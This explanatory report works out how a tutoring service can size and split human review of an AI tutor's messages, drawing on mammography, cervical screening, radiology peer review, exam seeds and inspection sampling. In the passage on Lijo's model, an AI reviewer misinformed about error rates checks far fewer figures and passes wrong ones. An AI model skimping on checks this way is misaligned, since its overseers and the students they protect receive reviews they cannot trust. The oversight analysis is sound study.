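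Reading mammograms is closer to the reviewer's job than spotting a momentary double jump, because a mammogram, like a tutor's message, stays on the screen until the reader moves on. In *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) examined four years of records from one screening centre, covering seven readers and more than 170,000 cases. They compared the first ten cases each reader examined after a break of over an hour with the next ten. Readers recalled women for further tests at a rate 2.3% higher in the first ten.

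If the 2.3% is a relative difference, the effect is small. The readers recalled between 3.6% and 5.9% of women, so it would mean about one extra recall per 1,000. A drop within the first 20 cases is early for tiredness, and readers may just be overcautious when they start. The comparison also doesn't show whether the extra women recalled had cancer. Two years later, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, still wrote that little was known about such patterns in radiologists.

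So a tutoring service has good reason to expect lapses from someone who watches live conversations for hours, but much less reason to expect them from someone who reads logged conversations at their own pace. An Eedi tutor with 11 seconds per draft falls somewhere between the two.

### Rare errors

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published the first experiment on rarity in this kind of search in 2005, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Volunteers looked for a target in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. This tendency to miss things more often when they are rare is called the low-prevalence effect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that the targets were tools, in images meant to capture some of the clutter of medical and luggage X-rays.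 The volunteers were not experts, because no radiologist has time to read thousands of images for an experiment.

Evans and colleagues avoided that problem by adding test cases to radiologists' normal screening work. With the consent of 14 radiologists at a large hospital, they mixed in 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising a test case. Nine months after the last test cases were added, six of the 14 read all 100 in a single sitting of about three hours.

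In ordinary work the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six readers later found seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the cancers were visible. The false alarm rate was somewhat lower in ordinary work (20% against 27%), though that difference could be due to chance. The phases differed in setting as well as in how rare cancer was, since one took place in a clinic and the other in a laboratory. But having real patients in the clinic should have made the radiologists more careful there. They also did better in a three-hour sitting, which suggests that tiredness mattered less than how often they expected to see cancer.

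Similar effects appear in cytologists, who look for abnormal cells in cervical screening samples, and in newly trained airport screeners.

Most experiments use targets that are far more common than a tutor's serious errors. The best evidence on very rare targets comes from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search simulated X-rays of luggage for 78 banned items. According to APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary of research on about 200 million searches, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Mitroff and Biggs (2014) report in *The ultra-rare-item effect* that detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

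The result is worrying for tutoring, even though players of a phone game have less at stake than a teacher. Detection depended on how rare each particular item was, so reviewers who often see clumsy hints and wrong sums may keep catching them but still overlook a student's remark about being hit, if such a remark comes up only once a term.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

The leading account is that when errors are rare, reviewers need something to look more suspicious before they call it an error, and they spend less time searching before they give up. A reviewer who has read 2,000 correct messages is therefore more likely to excuse an odd sentence about fractions, and to stop reading after the first line.

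Psychologists model the first threshold with two overlapping bell curves. Every message arouses some level of suspicion in the reviewer. Sound messages form one curve, messages with errors form another further to the right, and the reviewer marks everything beyond the threshold. The distance between the curves is

d′ = z(s) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Psychologists call d′ "sensitivity", but it is not the reviewer sensitivity s. A reviewer can have the same d′ all year and a much lower s in December, simply by becoming more reluctant to mark anything.

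*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Making targets rarer raised people's threshold for reporting one by 1.80 on a standard scale where 0.8 counts as large. It had no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′). Professionals did not differ clearly from novices. The true shift in threshold may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and usable data were available for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.

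A higher threshold doesn't seem to explain all of the increase in misses. According to the formula, a threshold change just large enough to cut false alarms from 27% to 20% would have raised misses from 12% to about 17%, but they rose to 30%. With 50 cancers, the gap could partly be due to chance, but it would also be consistent with the radiologists giving up their search sooner.

Giving up sooner can even be sensible. Lijo models a worker who checks AI drafts and weighs minutes of checking against the cost of a missed error. Checking pays only if the error rate is above

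κ ÷ (c − R),

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, c is the cost of missing it and R is the cost of repairing it, all in minutes. Suppose κ is one minute and one message in 10,000 contains a serious error. Checking is then worthwhile only if missing an error costs at least 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours, more than repairing it. A missed disclosure of abuse is plainly worse than that and a wrong median probably isn't. But the reviewer doesn't bear the cost in either case, and may settle on the amount of checking that suits the medians. Lijo tested the model only on an AI reviewer. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none.

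### When rarity has the opposite effect

When errors are rare, people can also become more willing to call something an error. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted gradually varying items without feedback. As one category became rarer, people stretched it to include borderline cases. In one version, they started calling purple dots blue when blue dots became scarce. A reviewer who rarely sees a dangerous reply might likewise start marking abrupt ones.

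Which effect appears seems to depend on whether people learn the right answer after each decision. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, rarity made people more reluctant to report a problem if they received feedback, but the low-prevalence effect disappeared without it. Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, feedback after every decision was associated with a larger shift in the threshold. This makes sense because, when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find.

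Reviewers of a tutor's messages rarely find out whether they were right, so laboratory figures may overstate the problem for them. But radiologists also get only partial feedback in the clinic, and they still missed far more cancers there. A tutoring service can't tell from this research which way its own reviewers' judgments will shift.

### What planted-error studies leave out

The experiments that measured how many AI errors people catch all made errors common. About a quarter of the scores analysed in the video study by Dong and colleagues were wrong, and four of the 18 drafts given to each physician contained errors. A deployed AI tutor might make one serious error in 10,000 messages.

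The video raters caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the sound scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.13. Reviewers at a tutoring service could hardly go on objecting to 10% of sound messages, because they would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each serious error they read. The formula gives a rough idea of what could happen if they needed stronger evidence before marking a message but stayed just as good at telling errors from sound messages. The last column is for the service with ten serious errors among its 100,000 weekly messages.

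| False-alarm rate | Share of errors caught (s) | Chance of catching at least one of the ten errors by reading everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (as measured) | 44% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 30% | 97% |
| 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 12% | 71% |

Nobody has shown that reviewers of a tutor would shift this far, and the calculation assumes normal distributions. It also leaves out the tendency to stop reading sooner, which would lower the figures further. Sensitivity measured in a session with many errors is therefore better treated as an upper estimate of the share of errors the same people will catch in routine work.

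### Breaks, feedback and second readers

Breaks help with tiredness. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour rest, a telephone call in the middle of the task, or feedback on how people were doing reduced or removed the decline. Urging them to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Nobody has shown that short breaks help people who read transcripts, but they take so little time that a service may as well schedule them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating people between tasks, or between working with and without AI, which would also maintain the skills they need for checking.

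A rested reviewer still faces one serious error in 10,000 messages, and most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. The effect persisted when people had to wait before answering, when an eye tracker showed them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at, and when the image was split in half. Filming people improved their detection overall but didn't change the effect of rarity. Adding a second reader has had mixed results.

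Feedback after every decision is more likely to do harm, for the reason given above. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who check identity documents for rare fakes, advises against it. False feedback can help, since in experiments that Caruso and colleagues cite, people wrongly told that they had missed targets became more willing to report one, and found more. But reviewers would probably soon stop trusting a service that lied to them about their mistakes.

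One change of instructions did eliminate the effect. When researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was present, people often picked the actual target. The effect came back when other researchers added a second step, in which the same person decided whether the chosen item was a target.

A tutoring service could try splitting the review between two people. One reviewer would pick the most doubtful message out of every 20, and a colleague would judge only those. If the first reviewer always picked the message with a serious error when there was one, the colleague would see such an error in about one message in 500 instead of one in 10,000. That is still rare, and the arrangement is untested.

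### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

The best-supported remedy is to add errors so that they are less rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven approaches in 2007, and only bursts of common targets with feedback improved detection of rare ones, though they also produced more false alarms. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a later test in which newly trained airport screeners examined five sets of bags, with weapons scarce in all but the fourth. The screeners did better on the fourth set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth.

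At many airports, software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and explosives into the images of passengers' bags throughout the day. When a screener spots one, the software immediately tells them that the image was fake. According to CASRA (2021), a Swiss security research centre, this raises the share of bags that appear to contain a banned item to about 2–4%. Airports use the system mainly for training and monitoring individual screeners, and in the United States a screener whose monthly score falls too low has to retrain.

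Becker and colleagues tested whether scattering planted targets among the real displays also helps people find real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and a tenth of the 250 real displays contained a T. Adding 50 planted displays, each followed by feedback, helped students find a larger share of the real targets without raising false alarms. In a later experiment with two targets and an eye tracker, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The students looked first at letters that resembled the target planted most often, but they didn't look at more letters. The benefit seems to come from making the target appear more common, rather than from the feedback alone.

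When students searched for both T and O and the researchers planted only one of them, detection improved only for the planted letter. Searching for letters on a screen is very different from reviewing conversations with children, but the finding probably carries over. Planting wrong medians would then keep reviewers alert to wrong medians but not to hints of abuse, so a service that wants reviewers to notice those has to plant them too, in as many forms as it can think of.

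The benefit may also wear off quickly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes people overseeing an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that nothing drew attention to. People fixed 12 of 24 defects when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that planting one error a week would do little. People who missed a defect were often highly confident, so asking reviewers whether they feel alert is a weak check.

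Matching the lower end of the airport range would take about 20 planted errors for every 1,000 real messages. Those 1,000 messages contain 0.1 real serious errors on average, so almost every error reviewers caught would be planted. Reviewers might start to treat a child's disclosure as another test. To prevent this, the software should reveal that a message was planted only after the reviewer has reported it, as Evans and colleagues arranged for their test mammograms. The service also has to remove planted messages from its error counts, stop an invented disclosure from reaching a school, and, where people review messages before they are sent, block any planted error a reviewer approves.

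A service can use planted errors to test whether reviewers tire, if it records when in a session each one appeared. Distinguishing a catch rate of 44% early in a session from 34% later would require about 370 planted errors in each half, which would take about nine months at 20 a week.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases in a breast screening task did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each case.

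### Are planted errors easier to spot?

Projected threat images can look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had screeners rate a representative sample of these images. The screeners saw visual flaws in 24% of them and an unrealistic scenario in 26%, and 34% had at least one of the two. The researchers think the system still serves its purpose, because two-thirds of the images looked real. But a screener who learns to spot the flaws can score well every month without getting better at finding guns.

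Reviewers could recognize errors planted in an AI tutor's messages in similar ways. A message written by staff may be shorter than the tutor's usual replies, or may not fit what the student said two lines earlier. Changing one detail of a real message, such as a 5 to a 4, avoids most of these problems. Real errors from past logs are even more natural, but past reviewers caught them, so they are probably easier to spot than the errors they missed.

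Evans and colleagues addressed that problem well by taking some of their 50 cancers from mammograms that an earlier reader had passed as normal. The cancers were visible on these mammograms in hindsight, after a later screening had found them. A tutoring service can likewise use errors that its reviewers approved and that a student, a teacher or a second reader later exposed, though collecting enough of them may take a while.

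### Reading distressing conversations

Flagged review gives a few people most of the worst conversations. In the earlier example, the filter sent its reviewers 40 of the month's 50 harmful conversations. Mackworth, Wolfe and Becker measured how many targets people found, not what the work did to them, and targets such as a letter T aren't upsetting. Their results therefore can't show how long a person can read about abuse and self-harm before it affects their judgement or health. Planting adds to the distressing material reviewers read, because an invented disclosure has to be convincing to be useful, and reviewers don't know it's invented when they open it.

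## Has checking a random share worked in other fields?

Checking a random share has worked only partly in other fields. It catches few of the individual mistakes, and organisations that have done it for years have added other checks or moved away from it. Cervical smear laboratories in the United States reread at least 10% of the slides they pass as negative, but the law also requires them to recheck slides from particular patients. Many radiology departments are replacing random checks with discussion of cases in which someone already suspects a mistake. Exam boards in England mostly test examiners with planted answers.

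### Cervical smears

To check a cervical smear, a screener looks at a slide of cells from the neck of the womb under a microscope for any that could become cancerous. US federal regulations (eCFR) require a supervisor to confirm every slide that a screener reads as abnormal. A supervisor or experienced colleague must also reread at least 10% of the cases read as negative. The laboratory picks these at random from its whole caseload, but has to include some patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. It can't report the result of a selected case until the second reader has finished, so about one negative case in ten is reviewed before the result is sent.

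Suppose a laboratory reads 10,000 cases as negative, but 50 of them contain abnormal cells that the screeners missed. A random 10% sample would include about five of the 50, and the second reader may miss some of those too. *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening*, a review, puts the sensitivity of smear reading in published studies at roughly 30% to 87%. At those rates, second readers would find between 1.5 and 4.4 of the 50 on average. Slides that one screener has already misread are probably harder than most, which would lower that number, while adding high-risk patients to the sample would raise it.

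British laboratories adopted a different method in the 1990s. A second person took a quick look at every slide that the first had passed. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, reports that experts recommended looking at all such slides for 60 seconds rather than fully rereading 10% of them, because research had shown the quick look to be as sensitive in preventing missed cases. By 1999, all Welsh laboratories and 96% of English ones used some form of quick review.

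The table continues the example of 50 missed cases. It assumes a second reader spots 60% of them at normal speed and 30% in a one-minute look. Both percentages are invented. Normal speed here is 4.8 minutes a slide, the fastest average pace US law allows.

| | Full reading of a random 10% | One-minute look at every slide |
|---|---|---|
| Slides reread | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Time | 80 hours | 167 hours |
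| Missed cases among them | 5 | 50 |
| Missed cases recovered | 3 | 15 |

The quick look takes about twice as long in total as the 10% sample and recovers five times as many cases. It would still recover more if it found only 7% of the missed cases.

A tutoring service could likewise ask reviewers to skim many conversations instead of reading a few closely. This would suit errors that are easy to spot, such as a tutor posting a finished program in reply to a small question. It wouldn't help with the tutor that rejected x = 4, because a reviewer has to solve the equation to see the mistake.

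Quick looks can also measure how good the main readers are. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* describes a laboratory at the McGill University Health Center where screeners gave 51,792 routine smears a quick look before the full reading, over 16 months. Most took 45 to 90 seconds a slide. If the quick look caught an abnormal slide that the full reading passed, it counted as a miss by the full reader. Two people reviewing a tutor's messages could check each other this way without planting any errors. However, the method makes both reviewers look better than they are, because it never counts an error that both missed.

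US law also limits how fast screeners work. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and examining that many must take at least eight hours. This is an absolute maximum, and laboratories may not use it as a target. The Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, has proposed a limit of 80 for gynecologic slides. An Eedi tutor working at full capacity had about 11 seconds per draft. Drafts are much quicker to read than slides, but nobody has set a safe pace for reviewing them.

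Each screener also has a personal limit, which a supervisor sets partly from the results of the 10% review and reconsiders at least every six months. The review finds too few misses to judge one person reliably. Someone who passes 100 slides a day for 120 working days has about 1,200 of them reread. If 0.5% of those contain a missed case and the second reader spots half, the second reader will find three misses on average. For a colleague who misses twice as many, the average would be six, but in about one comparison in five, the worse screener would look as good or better by chance.

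The law therefore requires other checks besides the random share. When a laboratory finds cancer or a serious precancerous change, it must recheck any negative slides it still holds from that patient's previous five years. If this changes her current care, the laboratory must tell her doctor. It must also compare serious findings with any tissue samples it has and work out the cause of any mismatch.

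*Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* (Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski, 2023) describes a similar check across the whole of Poland. The researchers matched screening records with the national cancer registry to find negative smears from the 42 months before a cancer diagnosis. Three pathologists, each with 30 years' experience, then reread these slides independently. The researchers mixed in two other slides for each suspect one, so the pathologists couldn't assume that every slide was a mistake. Some of the suspect slides contained no abnormal cells, so even a perfect reader would have passed them.

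### Radiology

Radiologists check one another with little extra work through RADPEER, a scheme that the American College of Radiology (ACR) started in 2002. ACR's *RADPEER* explains that a radiologist reading a new scan may look at the patient's previous one anyway, and can form an opinion of a colleague's earlier report at the same time. The radiologist scores that report from 1 for agreement to 4 for clear disagreement, according to Orenstein's *Peerless Review*. The title of a 2019 paper by Abujudeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, *Forty-One Million RADPEER Reviews Later*, puts the number of reviews at 41 million.

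The American College of Radiology (ACR) requires score-based review programmes to select scans at random, follow a regular schedule and produce summary statistics for each doctor, but it doesn't specify what share of scans to check. Diagnostic Imaging reports that some radiologists review the first two cases after lunch. Selection is also less random because colleagues can score a scan this way only if the patient comes back for another, which excludes patients who went to a different hospital after a missed diagnosis.

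*A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, a pilot study, notes that schemes like RADPEER record fewer serious discrepancies than might be expected, while some blinded studies have found radiologists disagreeing in 30% of cases or more. Some radiologists think this is because their colleagues are reluctant to criticise one another. The pilot study suggests the gap may also arise because research studies include more abnormal scans, which cause most of the disagreements, and record a wider range of findings than an ordinary report does. The gap therefore probably overstates how much reviewers hold back.

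In *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies*, senior radiologists checked trainees' provisional reports on 1,250 CT scans, and their final reports differed in 14% of cases. In 3%, the difference was clinically significant and the trainee should have got it right. Trainees make more mistakes than qualified radiologists, so these rates don't apply to RADPEER. The seniors were also correcting juniors as part of their job, which is easier than marking down a colleague.

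Reviewers also disagree about the scores. For *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, 21 people scored the same discrepancies with the RADPEER scale. Their agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.11). Kappa rose only to 0.20 when the researchers reduced the scale to whether a case needed further review. In 20 cases, the raters disagreed about whether there was a discrepancy at all. When reviewers disagree this much, even a large random sample can't produce a trustworthy error rate.

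Several departments have therefore stopped scoring. Donnelly, Larson and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Suggestions on How to Move From Peer Review to Peer Learning*, report that random audits at their hospitals rarely found serious errors. They learned of most such errors from referring doctors, surgical results, case conferences, complaints and incident reports. They recommend "peer learning", in which radiologists submit instructive cases, including good catches, and discuss them at meetings without scores or names.

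The four authors disagree about whether to keep any random audits. Some of their hospitals have dropped the audits or may do so. Others find them useful for particular weaknesses, such as poor follow-up recommendations and badly structured reports. This fits the sampling formulas, since those faults are common enough to appear in a small sample.

According to Health Imaging, Larson and others accepted in an earlier article that a department without scores can't use peer review to judge a doctor's competence. Donnelly and colleagues would handle doubts about a particular doctor through a separate process, because people are less willing to share their mistakes with someone who is grading them. The department also can't tell how often errors occur from cases that colleagues chose to submit.

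The evidence that peer learning works better is still thin. Donnelly and colleagues describe their experience but give no figures. Radiology Business describes a comparison in one abdominal imaging department with ten radiologists. The researchers concluded that collecting errors from several sources could "substantially increase the number of educational error cases". More cases would help a department learn, but the comparison doesn't show that its radiologists then miss less. Dissatisfaction with the old system is easier to document. ARRS's *Pearls and Pitfalls of Peer Learning* cites a 2020 survey in which nearly half of 742 US radiologists said they learned too little from peer review.

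ACR has accepted peer learning as an alternative route to accreditation since 2021, according to its *Bringing Peer Learning to Accreditation*. It has announced a successor to RADPEER for summer 2026 that combines the two approaches.

### Exam marking

Exam boards in England check their examiners during marking. Ofqual, the exams regulator, counted more than 17 million scripts in summer 2025, mostly for GCSEs and A-levels, which students usually take at 16 and 18. Boards filled about 73,000 examiner contracts to mark them.

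Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) explains the main method for checking on-screen marking. Before marking starts, senior examiners choose some real answers and agree on a mark for each. Software then mixes these "seeds" into an examiner's work without identifying them. If the examiner's mark is too far from the agreed one, the exam board may pause or stop that examiner, provide retraining, and recheck earlier marking. At WJEC, one of the boards, a stopped examiner has to discuss the problem with a senior colleague and mark more test items before resuming normal marking. Examiners who mark on paper send samples of their work to a senior examiner instead.

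Seeds typically make up about 5% of an examiner's work. If an examiner starts to misjudge one answer in five badly enough to fail a seed, they will fail their first seed after about 100 answers on average. That is soon enough to limit the damage, especially if the board rechecks those 100 answers.

Seeds can also measure marking across a whole subject. In 2015, examiners marked about 2.2 million physics seeds, according to figures in *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016). They gave exactly the agreed mark 94.7% of the time and were off by two or more marks 0.6% of the time. Most physics questions are short and have a clear answer.

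Marking is much less consistent in subjects that depend more on judgement. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira's update of *Marking consistency metrics* used 16.2 million seed marks from summer 2017 to estimate how often students receive the grade that senior examiners' marks would have given them. The chance was 96% for one mathematics qualification and 52% for one in English language and literature. For every qualification, students had at least a 95% chance of being within one grade of the senior examiners' grade. The researchers counted only the senior examiners' mark as correct. The chances would have been somewhat higher if they had been able to count other defensible marks too.

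Examiners' consistency on six-mark questions stayed about the same from 2013 to 2017. Seeding may have prevented a decline, but the study had no comparison group without seeds. Seeding didn't make English marking as consistent as mathematics marking. Stopping more examiners probably wouldn't do so either, because many disagreements come from the subject rather than from carelessness.

Rhead and colleagues also explain how seeds can give a misleading result. A board could raise its figures by choosing answers that are easy to mark. Examiners may remember a seed they have seen before. Disagreement from most examiners suggests that the agreed mark itself might be wrong.

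Good seed results don't show how many students get the wrong grade. In *How many exam grades include marking errors?*, a critic's analysis, Sherwood (2026) complains that Ofqual's statistics don't give the share of grades with marking errors. EdCentral, summarising another of Sherwood's articles, reports that about 330,000 challenges to grades in 2024 uncovered 220,000 marking errors and changed almost 75,000 grades. These figures show that many errors got past the checks during marking, but they can't provide the share of all grades with errors, because schools and students don't choose at random which grades to challenge.

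Ofqual is also considering whether AI could help with these checks on human marking. Its *Using AI in marking* (2026) rules out AI as the only marker for now but calls it promising for quality assurance.

### How checking an AI tutor differs from checking people

Catching a fault is more valuable with an AI tutor than with a human screener or examiner, because the tutor repeats its faults on a far larger scale. A laboratory can help one patient when a second reader finds a missed case on a smear, whereas developers who learn that their tutor teaches a wrong rule for dividing fractions can correct it for every student at once.

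Suppose the faulty rule would produce 100 wrong messages a week through a 40-week school year. Reviewers who know the right rule and read a random 1% of messages would catch the fault after about a week on average. If the developers then fixed it promptly, they would prevent most of the 4,000 errors. If the tutor instead made 4,000 unrelated slips over the year, the same reviewers would catch about 40, and correcting those would do little to prevent the rest. Most of the errors that smear laboratories miss are more like these unrelated slips.

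The service can also search its logs for other students who received the wrong rule. This is like the laboratory's five-year search through one patient's slides, but it can cover everyone who used the tutor. Its success depends on how much the faulty messages vary. Searching for a particular phrase about fractions may find most of the replies that gave the wrong rule, but no phrase will find every reply that overlooked a student's remark about being hit.

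A fix can also fail. An examiner who has understood a correction will usually apply it to similar answers, but a new instruction to a language model may work for one wording of a question and not another, or may cause other problems. The developers have to test the instruction and then read new messages.

Random checks also tell reviewers more about a tutor than about any one person on a team. If 20 screeners share 1,000 rechecked slides equally, each has only 50, and a screener with no errors in those 50 could still have an error rate of up to about 6%. If reviewers find no errors in 1,000 messages from one version of a tutor, the upper limit is 0.3%, before allowing for errors they overlook. The advantage shrinks if the tutor is reliable in algebra but poor in statistics, because reviewers then have to check each subject separately.

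However, a record of good work stays informative for longer when it belongs to a person than when it belongs to an AI tutor. A laboratory can reasonably reassess a screener every six months, because her skill is unlikely to change completely overnight. A tutor's developers can replace its model in an evening, and last month's clean sample may then be a poor guide to what students see tomorrow. Exam boards guard against a similar problem by requiring every examiner to mark a set of real answers to the required standard before marking begins. The fixed set of questions that helps a company notice unannounced changes could also be used to test each new version of a tutor before students use it. As with exam seeds, the result will look better than it should if the questions are too easy or if the developers have tuned the tutor to pass them.

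A service can also retrain a reviewer who misses planted errors, as an exam board retrains an examiner, but that doesn't improve the AI tutor.

Reluctance to report a colleague's errors, a problem in radiology, should be less of a problem when teachers review an AI tutor's messages. But a reviewer who works for the company that sells the tutor may still prefer a low error count.

Checks may also make people more careful, because they know someone could reread their work. A tutoring service can't count on that effect with an AI tutor, so its review improves the tutor only when somebody acts on what the reviewers find.

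Evidence that arrives later is the hardest part of medical review to copy. Reviewers can use a cancer registry to link a diagnosis to an old slide, but there is no registry for linking a student's failed exam or a child's injury to a tutor's message. Schools could report some cases to the service, although the student, the teacher and the company may never realise that a particular message mattered.

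A check can also stop working without anyone noticing. Exam boards sample teachers' marking of coursework and adjust it if it is too strict or too generous. Kenney (2026) reports in *Pearson fined over 14-year failure to spot marking check issue* that Ofqual fined the exam board Pearson £420,000 because a change Pearson made to such a check in 2011 went unnoticed until 2025. Pearson said it couldn't determine whether the change had affected students. A tutoring service's sampling software could fail in a similar way, for instance by leaving out every conversation from newly added schools. Reviewers who still received their usual number of messages would have no reason to suspect a problem.

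## How should a tutoring service set its review rate?

A tutoring service should set its review rate by deciding what it wants review to achieve, then working out how many messages its staff need to read to achieve it. A service that sends a million messages a week can estimate how often a common fault occurs by reading 1,500 of them, but it would have to read at least 500,000 to catch half of its serious errors.

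### What it costs to read a million messages

Assuming each message takes 30 seconds to read, reviewing 1% of a million messages a week takes about 83 hours, or two to three full-time jobs. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten serious errors, reviewers who miss nothing would have to read 26% of the messages. That takes about 2,170 hours a week, or more than 60 jobs. If reviewers needed five minutes a message, as the EPFL instructor did for long answers, these figures would be ten times higher.

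The table shows how the work depends on the aim, for reviewers who notice every error.

| Aim | Messages to read each week | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Measure a fault that affects about 4% of messages to within 1 percentage point | 1,500 | 12.5 |
| Bring the upper limit on serious errors down to 0.1%, if the sample is clean | 3,000 | 25 |
| Have a 95% chance of catching at least one serious error, if there are 100 a week | 30,000 | 250 |
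| The same, if there are ten a week | 260,000 | 2,170 |
| Catch half of all serious errors | 500,000 | 4,170 |

If reviewers notice only half of the serious errors they read, the last four rows double.

US government guidelines from 2018 took a similar approach to improper payments. They called for agencies to estimate the share of improper payments to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*). This sets the precision of the estimate and leaves each agency to work out how many payments to check.

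### Dividing the time between flagged and random messages

A service with 83 hours a week could divide them like this:

| What reviewers read | Messages | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged by software, students or teachers | 5,000 | 42 |
| A random sample of all messages | 3,000 | 25 |
| Extra random messages from small groups, such as the youngest students | 1,000 | 8 |
| Planted errors and second readings of approved messages | 1,000 | 8 |

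Suppose the week's messages contain 100 serious errors, 60 of them among the 5,000 flagged messages, and reviewers notice half of the errors they read. They would catch about 30 in the flagged messages. If they spent all 83 hours on random messages instead, they would catch one every two weeks. If they spent all 83 hours on the flagged messages and the next 5,000 most suspicious ones, and those contained ten more errors, they would catch about 35. Spending time on the other three rows therefore means catching about five fewer errors a week, but it lets the service learn how often the tutor makes ordinary mistakes, whether the filter is missing some kind of fault, and how much its reviewers overlook.

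The US Internal Revenue Service divides its audits in a similar way. It selects most returns by risk, to collect unpaid tax, but also audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year to estimate how much tax people underreport. Henderson and colleagues used past random audits to simulate other ways of selecting returns. Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment brought in a lot of money but gave badly biased estimates of total underreported tax. Adding even a few random audits greatly reduced the bias.

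The IRS also uses its random audits, not its risk-based ones, to build a model that picks risky returns. A tutoring service could likewise use its random sample to improve its filter, because a filter trained only on the messages it flagged gets no examples of the faults it missed. This would work better for common faults than for rare, serious ones, since a weekly sample of 3,000 random messages would contain a serious error only about one week in four.

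The number of flags can also jump when the tutor hasn't changed. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had a language model sort 1,200 British parliamentary questions by topic, using eight versions of the instructions and output format. Accuracy stayed between 68% and 70%, but a rule that sent low-scoring answers to a human flagged 0.9% of them under one version and 41% under another. Some of that gap may come from how the experiment extracted the scores. On a million messages, those rates would mean 75 hours of reading versus more than 3,400. A service can avoid such jumps by reading a fixed number of the most suspicious messages instead of everything above a threshold. Staff should still read every alert about a child in danger.

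### A plan that adjusts itself

In 1943, Harold Dodge of the Bell Telephone system published a factory inspection method that raises and lowers the review rate automatically. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) describes it. Inspectors check every item until they have seen *i* sound ones in a row, then check only a random share *f*. As soon as they find a faulty item, they go back to checking everything.

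Take a tutor with an error rate (p) of 0.1%, and let i be 1,000 and f be 5%. Reviewers need to read about 1,720 messages on average to see 1,000 sound ones in a row. The sampling phase then lasts for 1 ÷ (f p), or 20,000 messages on average, of which they read 1,000. They therefore read about 2,720 of every 21,720 messages, or 12.5%. The general formula for the share read is

F = f ÷ (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i).

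So even perfect reviewers would let 87.5% of the errors through. The plan does more when the tutor gets worse:

| Error rate before review | Share of messages read | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5.5% | 0.009% |
| 0.1% | 12.5% | 0.087% |
| 0.25% | 39% | 0.15% |
| 0.5% | 89% | 0.06% |

The last column never rises much above 0.15%, whatever the error rate before review. Dodge designed the plan to guarantee such a limit, but the guarantee depends on conditions that a tutor may not meet.

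One assumption of the plan is that reviewers notice every error. Reviewers who miss half of the errors see longer runs of apparently error-free messages, so they return to sampling sooner. At an error rate of 0.1%, they would read 8% of messages and catch 4% of the errors.

Dodge also assumed a stable error rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without that assumption. For the plan above, this limit is about 1.9%, more than twelve times Dodge's. It describes the worst case, in which errors always arrive when inspectors are checking least. That is unlikely with a tutor, though a bad update released during a sampling phase would have a similar effect for a while.

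The plan lowers the error rate only if reviewers read messages before students do, and it would be very hard to staff. A million messages a week is about 100 a minute, so checking them all would take about 50 reviewers at once. At an error rate of 0.1%, these reviewers would have to start about 46 times a week and work for around 17 minutes each time. Hryniewicz considers the switch to full checking after a single fault the plan's weakest point. In a later version, inspectors return to full checking only if a second fault follows soon after the first. Girshick (*Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, 1948) suggested switching between a strict sampling rate and a reduced one, which would suit a tutoring service better.

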